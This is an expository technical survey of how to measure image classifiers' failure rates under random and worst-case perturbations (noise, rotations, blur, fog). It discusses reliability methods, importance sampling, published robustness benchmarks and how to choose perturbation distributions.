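Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied why accurate models make these errors. They generated 66 million images of curves and trained a network to recognise whether a curve crosses itself. Because they controlled the program that drew the curves, they could compute the true label of any curve and attack either the pixels or the parameters of the drawing.

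The network classified 98.75% of ordinary test images correctly. Pixel attacks of length 0.15 reduced this to 12.86%, and they worked on easy images as well as hard ones. When the attack could change only the drawing parameters, accuracy never fell below 94.8%, and the remaining errors tended to be on borderline images. Kindermans and Staats conclude that most pixel attacks succeed by producing images unlike anything in the training data. Adding pixel noise during training made these attacks more than 90% less effective.

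This last result fits the half-space formula. If the boundary is flat, a network that misclassifies fewer than 3% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.08 has no error within 0.15 of the original image. The formula explains how close the nearest error is, given that a network fails in noise. The experiment with curves suggests why an accurate network fails in noise at all.

### Rotations, shifts and blur

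The √d gap is large only when a perturbation has many independent parameters. A rotation has one parameter, and a rotation combined with horizontal and vertical shifts has three, so the gap is a factor of 1 for the first and about 1.7 for the second. With so few parameters, a random perturbation is about as effective, for its size, as the best-chosen one.

If all angles are equally likely, the probability of landing in a failing interval is that interval's share of the range. A model that misreads the stop sign only between 12.2° and 12.8° fails on 1% of the range from −30° to 30°, and the rate would be the same wherever that 0.6° interval lay. A hundred random angles would include at least one failure about 63% of the time. With pixel noise, the probability of an error can be 10⁻⁹ even when the nearest error is at a distance of 0.60 from the original image and the noise is typically nine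 times that long.

Each added parameter makes it easier for random draws to miss failures. If the failing region covers a tenth of the range of every parameter, a random draw has a 10% chance of landing in it with one parameter and a 0.1% chance with three. With 3,072 parameters, the chance would be 10⁻³⁰⁷².

Random accuracy and worst-case accuracy can still differ greatly for rotations. If the model misclassified each image at 5% of angles, random accuracy would be 95% and worst-case accuracy would be zero. But random sampling would easily find these failures and measure their probability.

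### First-order reliability

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability. Under Gaussian noise, the probability density falls with distance from the clean image, so the most likely failure is the nearest error. If the decision boundary is flat, finding the nearest error also gives the failure probability.

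Structural engineers use this idea in the first-order reliability method (FORM). *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) describes FORM and its second-order counterpart as perhaps still the most important results behind modern engineering design codes. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) sets out FORM in four steps:

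1. Transform the random variables into independent standard Gaussian ones. For pixel noise, this only means dividing by σ.
2. Search for the failing point closest to the origin, and call its distance β.
3. Replace the true boundary with a flat one through that point.
4. Calculate the failure probability as Φ(−β).

For the stop sign with all angles equally likely, the transformation sends an angle θ to Φ⁻¹((θ + 30)/60). The first failing angle, 27.6°, becomes 1.75, so FORM gives a failure probability of Φ(−1.75), or 4.0%. This result is exact because there is only one parameter and one failing interval, which runs to the end of the range.

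For pixel noise with σ = 0.1, an attack that finds the nearest error at 0.60 gives β = 6 and a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. The search might take a few hundred gradient steps, while estimating the probability by direct sampling with a relative error of 10% would take 10¹¹ draws. But the estimate is very sensitive to the distance. If the attack stops at an error 10% farther away, at 0.66, the estimate is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, almost 50 times too low.

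The estimate can be wrong because the search misses the nearest failure point or because the boundary is not flat. In a two-variable example from *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), the important part of the boundary is roughly a quarter of a circle of radius 4.26 around the origin. FORM found a point at distance 4.38 after 122 evaluations and estimated a failure probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. The correct distance would have given 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is still too low because the region outside a quarter circle has a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

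Curvature can cause far larger errors in high dimensions. In the earlier example of a model that fails on everything more than 5.71 from the clean image, the true failure probability is 1%, but FORM gives less than 10⁻⁷⁰⁰. The second-order method (SORM) fits a curved surface at the nearest failure, which improves the estimate when the boundary is mildly curved. *Adaptive design of experiment via normalizing flows for failure probability estimation* (2023) notes that both methods may fail when the system is nonlinear or has several failure regions.

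### Importance sampling around the nearest error

Importance sampling can correct these approximations if the tester draws perturbations near the error, from a proposal distribution Q instead of the perturbation distribution P. With P(δ) and Q(δ) as their densities, the reweighting formula is

p = ∫ 1[s(x, δ) ≥ 0] × (P(δ)/Q(δ)) × Q(δ) dδ

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[s(x, δᵢ) ≥ 0] × P(δᵢ)/Q(δᵢ), with each δᵢ drawn from Q

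The ratio P/Q is the weight of a draw. The estimate is unbiased as long as Q can produce every failure that P can.

*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) gives the ideal proposal, which is P restricted to the failure set and divided by p. Every draw from it would fail and have weight p, so one draw would give p exactly. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because it depends on the unknown p.

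A practical choice is to re-centre the noise distribution on the nearest error. With a flat boundary, about half the draws fail, and at β = 6 around 700 draws give a relative error of 10%. Thales Group's *Statistical Reliability ML*, a software package for neural networks, provides both FORM and importance sampling. Both methods need the most probable failure point, which the package can find using attacks.

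The figure of 700 draws doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because P and Q differ along only one direction. If they differ along many, a few draws can dominate the weighted sum. For example, if the spread of Q is 10% too wide in one dimension, the mean squared weight rises from 1 to only 1.015. If it is 10% too wide in all 3,072 dimensions, the mean squared weight is 1.015 to the power 3,072, or about 10²⁰ (calculated before rounding 1.015).

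With σ = 0.1, noise drawn from P typically has a length of 5.54, give or take 0.07. Noise drawn from the wider Q has a length of about 6.10, so the two ranges barely overlap. A typical draw from Q has a weight of about 10⁻¹³, although the average weight is 1. The estimate will therefore almost always be far too low, until an extremely rare draw makes it far too high.

The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal by drawing samples from the current one, keeping those closest to failure, and fitting the proposal's parameters to them using the weights. It repeats this with stricter thresholds until the samples reach the failure set, then applies the reweighting formula to a final batch. Its thresholds resemble the levels in multilevel splitting, but it fits a distribution to the samples instead of copying and moving them.

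An unrestricted Gaussian proposal for 3,072 pixel values has 4.7 million variances and covariances, far too many to fit from a few thousand samples. Gao and Karniadakis note that Gaussian proposals collapse onto a thin shell in high dimensions. They build on an improved version that models direction and distance separately and replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one so that every sample contributes. They add a component that produces extreme values more often, and they start with 20 components for possible failure regions and remove the redundant ones.

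### Failures that the proposal misses

Even with well-behaved weights, a proposal centred on one error can miss other failure regions. Suppose a model has flat boundaries in two perpendicular directions, one at 5σ and one at 6σ, and the attack finds only the one at 6σ. The true failure probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With 10,000 draws centred on the error at 6σ, the chance that at least one reaches the other region is 0.3%, so the estimate is almost always about 10⁻⁹, which is 290 times too low. As with splitting, repeated runs would give similar estimates, so comparing them would not reveal the missed region.

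If the attack had found the error at 5σ and missed the other, the estimate would have been only 0.3% too low. Missing an error region matters more when it is about as close as the one found. A CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, and if all nine boundaries were equally far away in different directions, sampling around one would find only about a ninth of the total error rate.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), which applies importance sampling to autonomous vehicles, warns that rare failures lead to dangerous underestimates that are extremely hard to detect. One precaution is to use several centres, as Helal and Elvira do. Another is to draw a tenth of the samples from P itself, which caps every weight at 10. This prevents a few samples from dominating the sum, but finding a missed region still takes about as many samples from P as direct sampling would.

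### Learned failure predictors

A tester can also train a model to predict where failures will occur. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) builds its proposal distribution from a fast statistical approximation of the score that defines failure. The method works for problems with a continuous score, such as a classifier's margin.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had no such score, since each run either failed or didn't. They tested a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot, each controlled by a trained network. The tester could choose the starting condition x, such as the shape of the track, but couldn't control the other randomness in the run. Their predictor f(x) estimates the probability of failure from each starting condition.

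If the predictor is perfect, the best proposal is proportional to √f(x) × P(x). The square root appears because the same starting condition can lead to failure on one run and success on the next. For an image classifier without internal randomness, a given perturbation either always causes a failure or never does, so f is 0 or 1 and √f = f. The best proposal is then P restricted to the failure set, as before.

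To sample from the proposal, the program draws a starting condition x from P and accepts it with probability √f(x). It runs the simulation only for accepted conditions and gives each failure a weight of 1/√f(x). It then multiplies the average by the mean of √f over many draws from P. Estimating this mean takes little compute because it needs no simulations.

It is hard to get enough failures to train the predictor. The typical humanoid controller failed once in 110,000 runs, after training on only about 300,000. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records from earlier in the controller's training, when the controller failed more often. This assumes that weaker versions fail in similar situations to the final one.

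| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give medians over five controllers, and the last two give the number of runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability. The predictor reduced the work of finding a humanoid failure by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the work of measuring the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The second reduction is smaller because measuring the rate requires the proposal to cover all the dangerous starting conditions in the right proportions, while finding a failure requires only one of them.

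If the predictor gives a dangerous condition too low a probability, the program rarely tests it, and the estimate is often too low. Uesato and colleagues argue that training on weaker controllers makes the predictor more likely to set these probabilities too high instead. They also suggest running direct sampling alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using its result if it finds several failures.

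The paper says its results show good coverage, because badly undersampled failures would make the estimates vary enormously. But in a limited number of runs, a region that the program never samples adds no visible variation to the estimates. The stronger evidence is that the estimates matched reference failure rates from 5 million direct runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid.

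## Measured gaps between random and worst-case accuracy

Engstrom and colleagues measured random and worst-case accuracy over the same rotations and shifts, on networks that are now several generations old. They rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of their size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Their grid search tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image.

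### Rotations and shifts

The table gives the accuracy of networks with ordinary training. "Worst-of-10" is the share of images classified correctly under all of ten random draws.

| Dataset | Unperturbed | One random draw | Worst-of-10 | Gradient search | Every grid point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
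| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 63.12% | 31.42% |

Accuracy is higher under one random draw than over the full grid, by 58 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet. The grid figures are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, because a network can also fail between grid points. The grid's angles were 2° apart, and its ImageNet shifts were 12 pixels apart.

On MNIST, rotations alone caused errors on 29.0% of images and shifts alone on 10.2%, so at most 39.2% failed under one or the other. When the search could combine rotations and shifts, 74.0% failed. At least 34.8% of the images therefore failed only under a combination.

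Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, which could explain some of the errors. To check, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. On CIFAR-10, random accuracy rose to 70.23% and grid accuracy to 6.55%. On ImageNet, they fell to 46.59% and 15.38%. Lost content therefore can't account for most of the gap between random and grid accuracy.

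Gradient search with 200 steps per image found fewer failures than ten random draws on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it did about as well as a single random draw. Its estimate of worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.69%, but the true figure was at most 2.80%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on pixel attacks, it lowered accuracy to 33.24%, compared with 58.33% for one random draw and 6.02% for grid search.

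### How failures are spread over images

The network classified 20.13% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under all ten random rotations and shifts. If every image had the same failure probability, 39.07%, this figure would have been 0.6093¹⁰, or 0.7%. Some images must therefore fail under most rotations and shifts, while others rarely fail.

The images that the network gets wrong without any perturbation explain little of this. If those images always failed and all the others shared one failure probability, worst-of-10 accuracy would be 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 12.4% on ImageNet, where the measured figure was 47.83%.

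The ImageNet result also implies that at least 41% of images have a failure probability of 20% or less, although the average is 36.6%. An image with a failure probability above 20% passes all ten draws less than 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of the time, so a smaller share of images at or below 20% could not produce the 47.83% pass rate.

Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that most images failed at only a few grid points, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more of them. The failing angles for one image often lay in several separate intervals.

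Ten random draws missed many of the rarer failures. At least 17.3% of the CIFAR-10 images passed all ten but failed somewhere on the grid. An image counts against grid accuracy even if it fails at only one of the 775 points (0.13%), so a very low grid accuracy doesn't mean that most images fail at many points.

### Training on rotated and shifted images

Data augmentation applies a random rotation and shift to each training image. Worst-of-10 training makes ten randomly rotated and shifted copies of each image and trains the network on the copy with the highest loss. It takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

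| Dataset | Training | Unperturbed | One random draw | Every grid point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attacks | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
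| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation almost removed the loss of accuracy under random rotations and shifts, but about a third of the images that the network classified correctly under one random draw were still misclassified for at least one rotation and shift on the grid. Compared with augmentation, worst-of-10 training raised random accuracy by only 1.4 points but grid accuracy by 10.3 points, so a comparison based on random draws alone would have shown little difference between the two methods.

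Augmentation helped much less on ImageNet. It raised random accuracy by about five points and grid accuracy by 1.5, but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by ten. The augmented network was more accurate on randomly transformed images than on unperturbed ones, probably because its training included few upright, centred images. Worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unperturbed images. Barbany Mayor found that augmentation made networks less robust than ordinary training did, so its benefit may depend on the set-up.

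Ordinary training on these two datasets already included random cropping, which shifts the image. When Engstrom and colleagues left it out on ImageNet, worst-case accuracy again changed much more than average accuracy. Random accuracy fell by four points and grid accuracy by 15, to 16.52%.

In a majority vote, the network classifies several copies of an image, each rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most frequent label. Voting combined with worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, voting lowered grid accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%.

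Training on pixel attacks gave little protection against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy rose by three percentage points, and on MNIST it fell from 26.02% to 1.20%.

### Pixel noise and pixel attacks

PRBench covers 229 networks trained on seven datasets with 13 training methods. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random perturbations of each test image to estimate how often noise changes a correct answer, and ran four attacks to find the worst case. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with ordinary training kept 97.64% of its correct answers under uniform noise and none under the strongest attacks. With adversarial training, which uses PGD to attack each training image, it kept 99.63% of its correct answers under uniform noise and had 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack.

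The comparison is fair only if the noise and the attacks have the same limit. PRBench uses one symbol for both limits in its definitions, and it sets the limit to 8/255 for both the noise column labelled 0.03 and the attacks during adversarial training. The attack results also fit that limit. PRBench's adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 49.46% accuracy under 20-step PGD. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reports 45.80% for a ResNet-18 trained the same way, with a stated attack limit of 8/255. A noticeably different limit would have made the gap between the two figures much larger.

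Uniform noise is weak mainly because of its direction rather than its size, as in the half-space calculation. Its typical length is 58% of the longest change in the perturbation set.

The four attacks can also give different accuracies for the same network. One PRBench network was trained with the method of Robey and colleagues, which draws random perturbations and concentrates on those with the highest losses. Its accuracy was 41.79% under 10 steps of PGD and 33.45% under 20 steps, but zero under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. If PRBench had used only PGD, this network would have appeared robust to noise and partly robust to attacks.

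### Whether adversarial training improves random accuracy for free

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free". But they measure accuracy under noise only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and adversarial training reduces the number of such images. Multiplying each of their figures by the network's accuracy without noise gives its approximate accuracy under noise on all test images.

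| Network | Training | Unperturbed | Noise up to 8/255 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.85% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Uniform noise | 94.17% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 83.83% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 46.34% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 98.46% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 86.7% | 0.0% |
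| ViT-Large | Uniform noise | 98.04% | 97.5% | 95.2% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial | 87.85% | 87.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 43.05% |

At 8/255, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 has the lowest random accuracy of the three. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training prevents noise errors on 1.9% of test cases but adds errors on 11.0% of unperturbed images. The products slightly understate random accuracy, because noise sometimes corrects a wrong prediction. But noise would have to correct more than half of the adversarially trained network's errors for it to match the random accuracy of ordinary training, and noise rarely changes this network's predictions.

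At the stronger noise level of 0.12, however, the adversarially trained network has the highest random accuracy of the three ResNet-18s, 13 points above the one trained on uniform noise. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, because the uniform noise used in training went up to only 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on Gaussian noise had a random accuracy of 79.6% under uniform noise of up to 0.12, about the same as the adversarially trained network. Under Gaussian noise at the 0.12 setting, the Gaussian-trained network's accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 76.7% for the adversarially trained one.

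ViT-Large is a vision transformer with 307 million parameters, pretrained on other images. With ordinary training, it was more accurate than its adversarially trained version at every noise limit tested, including 0.12, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was still zero. A larger, pretrained network can therefore have much better random accuracy without any measurable improvement in worst-case accuracy.

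Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images so that a network isn't counted as robust for repeating the same wrong answer. This would make sense if their formula defined a correct answer as the label the network gave before the noise. But the formula uses the true label, so a repeated wrong answer would already count as a failure. Excluding these images is useful for measuring how often noise spoils a correct answer, but the result can't be used to tell which network makes fewer errors in noise.

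Another column in PRBench seems to use all the images. It gives the drop in accuracy under random noise from training images to test images, which is 11.4 points for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255. Adding this to a test accuracy of 99.63% would give an impossible training accuracy of 111%, while adding it to 83.5% gives 94.9%.

The choice of denominator also changes which training method scores higher under random rotations and shifts. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Engstrom and colleagues, random accuracy over all images is 60.93% with ordinary training and 58.33% with training on pixel attacks. Dividing by each network's accuracy on unperturbed images gives 66% for ordinary training and 73% for training on pixel attacks.

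Adversarial training also took about ten times as long, at 30 seconds per pass through the data, compared with three for ordinary or noise training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images and the larger difference between training and test results. But adversarial training clearly provides accuracy under attack, which noise training left at zero.

### Training for both quantities

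Some variants of adversarial training lose less accuracy. KL-PGD, which Zhang and colleagues added to the benchmark, searches for the perturbation that most changes the class probabilities, instead of the one with the highest loss. A ResNet-18 trained with KL-PGD had an accuracy of about 87.2% under random noise at 8/255 and 44.77% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was nearly four points higher than with PGD training under noise, but 1.6 points lower under attack.

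AT-PR was designed to improve robustness to noise. It runs several attacks on each training image and trains on the perturbed image that seems to lie in the widest region where the model fails. Its accuracy was 86.1% under random perturbations and 44.01% under AutoAttack. Both were slightly lower than with KL-PGD, and AT-PR took six times as long to train.

Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT) creates each training image from random pixels. It alternates small random changes with gradient steps that pull the image towards the original while raising the loss. PAT then gives less weight to images with a high loss. The table compares PAT with other methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

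| Training | Unperturbed | Correct answers kept, noise scale 0.1 | Correct answers kept, noise scale 0.2 | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 49.82% | 16.36% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 45.80% |
| CLP | 83.23% | 95.37% | 78.77% | 44.11% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 32.53% |

Clean logit pairing (CLP) penalises differences between a network's outputs for an unperturbed image and an attacked one. The noise in these tests was at least three times as large as the attack limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), so the noise and attack columns don't compare random and worst-case accuracy on the same set of perturbations. Each column can still be used to compare training methods. PAT scored 3.6 points higher than PGD training at the highest noise scale but 13.3 points lower under attack, so improving one kind of accuracy can make the other worse.

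The noise figures are well above unperturbed accuracy, so they evidently leave out images that the network misclassified without noise. Multiplying them by unperturbed accuracy puts CLP slightly ahead of PAT at a scale of 0.1 (79.4% vs. 78.8%) and PAT ahead at 0.2 (66.5% vs. 65.6%).

In the PAT paper, Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's lower accuracy under attack to its weighting, which makes the network concentrate less on extreme cases. Their test without the weighting doesn't support this explanation, because accuracy under PGD was still only 32.15%. The weights are also almost equal, because they are proportional to exp(−0.001 × loss), so a difference of 10 in the loss changes a weight by only 1%. The way PAT generates its images is a more likely cause.

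Removing the weighting lowered the noise figure at a scale of 0.2 by 0.8 points for this network and by 3.1 points for a wider network on CIFAR-100. It raised the figure by 0.05 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Because the weights are so similar, some of these differences may be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Blur, fog and brightness

ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) is the historical benchmark for average performance on corrupted images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five severity levels, and averages a network's errors over the levels. It then divides by the errors of an older network, AlexNet, so that harder corruptions don't dominate the total. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (2025) describes the corrupted image as the result of the clean image, the kind of corruption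 and the severity.

For one kind of corruption tested at five severity levels, random accuracy is the average accuracy over the levels when all five are equally likely. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly at all five. A tester who keeps the result for each image can calculate both from the same model runs. Published tables often give only the accuracy at each level. The lowest of these is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the network may misclassify other images at other levels.

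*AgroVisNet* (2026) reports that a network for recognising plant diseases classified 99.57% of unperturbed images correctly. When the images were brightened, accuracy fell to 90.21% at the first of five levels and 23.85% at the fifth, with an average of 56.39% over all five. Worst-case accuracy over these levels is therefore at most 23.85%, at least 32 points below the average. Under additive noise, accuracy was 97.11% at the second level and 20.16% at the fifth, so the average depends heavily on which levels are tested.

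In the PRoA experiments described earlier, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend did search separately for each image. For blur and for changes in brightness and contrast, the share of images classified correctly at every grid point was well below the accuracy under random perturbations.

A mild corruption can lower accuracy more than a severe one. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered accuracy on one set of questions by 8.1 points at low severity, more than most other corruptions did at high severity. In some cases, glass blur lowered accuracy more at low severity than at higher severity. A search that tried only the strongest blur would have missed the larger drop in those cases.

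*CrowdCC* (2026) applied 23 corruptions to models that count people in photographs. For all 23, average performance fell with each increase in severity, but the paper notes that this needn't hold for every image or model. Blurring the distant part of the scene caused the steepest change. It degraded performance by 17.71% at the lightest level and 181.89% at the highest, a tenfold difference that an average across levels hides.

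Worst-case search is harder for fog and haze because a single number describes them poorly. *AegisBench* (2026) tested systems that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images. At the highest severity, its smoke haze and dust haze leave almost the same contrast in the image (0.0475 and 0.0489), but the detector YOLOv11 found 39.1% of the people under one and 5.8% under the other. A search that varied only the density of the milder haze would have missed most of the drop in detection.

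Driving benchmarks often test only a few settings. *RESBev* (2026), which covers systems that build a top-down view of the road from six cameras, multiplies image brightness by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3 to imitate darkness. The last two settings are nearly the same, so averaging all three equally gives two thirds of the weight to very dark images. The range between 0.85 and 0.325 is untested. The fog densities are 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5, which leaves a similar gap between the first two.

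The same benchmark simulates camera failure by blacking out one, two or four of the six views, chosen at random. There are only 6 + 15 + 15 = 36 possible combinations, so a tester could run all of them on every scene and report the exact average and worst results.

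## Which perturbation distribution to assume

Suppose a model misreads a road sign only at rotations between 11.1° and 12.9°. This interval is 3% of the range from −30° to 30°, so the failure probability is 3% if all angles are equally likely. Now suppose the camera's mount has slipped, and the angles follow a Gaussian distribution centred on 12° with a standard deviation of 1.7°. The failure probability is now about 40%, although the model and the angles it fails on are the same.

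A model's failure probability is undefined without a stated distribution. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its failure probability depends on how often each image occurs. Pai's example, a detector of "No Entry" signs for taxiing aircraft, assumes a calibrated, stably mounted camera. The analysis therefore excludes images from a slipped mount, and someone still has to inspect the mounts to check that the assumption holds.

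Assuming all perturbations are equally likely isn't neutral either. The invented stop sign fails under blurs wider than 3.1 pixels, and the perturbation set contains widths from 0 to 4 pixels. The failure probability is 22.5% if all widths are equally likely, but 39.9% if all values of the squared width are.

### Evidence for a distribution

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that the Gaussian and uniform distributions in published tests are only illustrations. Testers are supposed to justify a distribution for each application, but Wang and colleagues think this is often infeasible. Some parts of the distribution can still be measured.

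Sensor noise is the easiest part of the distribution to specify. Light arrives as individual photons, so the number of electrons that a pixel collects varies by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. A tester can measure this variation, together with the noise from the electronics, by photographing a fixed target many times at several brightness levels. Noise with the same standard deviation at every pixel leaves out this dependence on brightness.

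For motion blur, a tester can estimate the distribution of blur widths by recording how the camera shakes during test drives. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns at 5° per second during a 20-millisecond exposure, it smears the image by about 1.7 pixels. The resulting distribution applies only to the vehicles, roads and speeds in those drives, and it leaves out blur caused by the motion of objects in the scene.

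Measuring each perturbation separately can miss how often they occur together. In the dark, a camera collects fewer photons and uses longer exposures, so noise and blur increase together. Suppose strong noise and strong blur each affect 10% of frames. If they were independent, 1% of frames would have both, but if they occur on the same dark frames, 10% do. A model that fails only when both are present would then fail ten times as often as it would if they were independent.

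Weather records show how often fog or heavy rain occurs at a place, but not how it looks to a particular camera. They can also lack rare conditions. If a condition has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in any hour, independently of other hours, it has a 42% chance of being absent from a year of hourly records. Real weather lasts several hours at a time, which makes it more likely that the records miss the condition.

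Researchers can use human recognition to set the limits of the perturbation set. Hu and colleagues did this by testing about 2,000 people on eight kinds of image change. On their 0-to-1 scale of visual change, the limit for artificial frost was 0.84 for the requirement based on true labels and 0.91 for the one based on the model's own labels. They limited visual change rather than each transformation's settings because the same setting can have opposite effects. For example, brightening an image makes objects easier to see if the image is dark but harder to see if it is already bright.

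These limits don't determine how likely each change is. Hu and colleagues' requirements use a given distribution over the transformation's settings and discard changes beyond the human limit. Two testers with the same limit but different distributions can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The formula also draws the setting independently of the image, so it can't make noise stronger in dark scenes except through the limit.

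To choose the transformations, Hu and colleagues used a checklist of hazards for computer vision and kept 954 of its 1,470 entries. They dropped those about timing, such as flickering lights, because testing them would require video rather than changes to a single image.

### Limiting how wrong the distribution can be

A tester who can't establish the exact distribution may still be able to limit the error. Let f be the density of the assumed distribution, g the density of the true one and F the failure set. If g is never more than c times f, then

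true failure probability = ∫ g(δ) dδ ≤ c ∫ f(δ) dδ = c × assumed failure probability, with both integrals over F

With the slipped mount, the true density peaks at about 14 times the uniform density. The bound is therefore 14 × 3%, or 42%, close to the actual 40%. If c times the assumed failure probability is at most 1, some distribution within the limit reaches the bound exactly, by having c times the assumed density everywhere in the failure set. The bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the failures or the true distribution.

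The same factor c applies to confidence bounds. After N draws without a failure, the 95% upper bound of 3/N becomes 3c/N. With c = 50, it takes 150 million draws instead of 3 million to show that the true failure probability is below one in a million.

The factor c is infinite if the true distribution includes perturbations that the assumed one excludes. One precaution is to mix some uniform sampling into the assumed distribution. If a tenth of the assumed distribution is uniform over the perturbation set, and the true density is never more than five times the uniform density, then c is at most 50 regardless of how the rest is distributed.

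For pixel noise, c can be enormous even when the two distributions look alike. Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values has independent Gaussian noise, and the true standard deviation is 1% smaller than assumed. The true density at zero noise is then 0.99⁻³⁰⁷², or about 2.6 × 10¹³, times the assumed density. It works better to draw a random noise level first, then draw noise at that level. If only the distribution of levels is in doubt, c depends only on the assumed and true densities of a single number, the level.

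### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst share α of random draws. In this example, a failure has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0. If the assumed failure probability is p = 0.1% and α = 2%, the worst 2% of draws include all the failures, so the average loss over that 2% is 0.1%/2% = 0.05.

This equals c × p with c = 50, because conditional value-at-risk is the highest average loss under any distribution whose density is at most 1/α times the assumed one. The average is highest when the 2% of perturbations with the highest loss each have 50 times their original weight. Together they then have all of the weight, so their average loss is the conditional value-at-risk.

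Robey and colleagues use an equivalent formula that is easier to compute. In terms of the tail share α, it is

CVaR = min over β of ( β + E[max(L − β, 0)]/α )

where L is the loss and E is the average under the assumed distribution. In the example, the minimum is at β = 0, which gives 0.001/0.02 = 5%. If p is 2% or more, the result is 100%.

A distribution that raises the failure probability from 0.1% to 5% can look very similar to the assumed one. It can give perturbations that cause failures 50 times their assumed weight while reducing the weight of all others by only 4.9%. If it were the true distribution, the difference would show up in the model's errors, since 59 independent perturbations drawn from it would include at least one failure 95% of the time.

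An ambiguity set contains the distributions that a tester considers possible. The table shows the highest failure probability in each of several such sets when the failure probability under the assumed distribution is 0.1%.

| Ambiguity set | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| Only the assumed distribution | 0.1% |
| Density at most 50 times the assumed one | 5% |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.05 | 5.1% |
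| Average log density ratio of at most log 50 | 66% |
| Every distribution on the perturbation set | 100% |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of perturbations. The fourth row averages under the true distribution, so the density ratio can go far above 50 in places. Its result is the entropic value-at-risk, which Zhao lists as another way to measure the tail. The second and fourth rows both use 50 but give very different answers, so a tester has to justify the kind of limit as well as its size.

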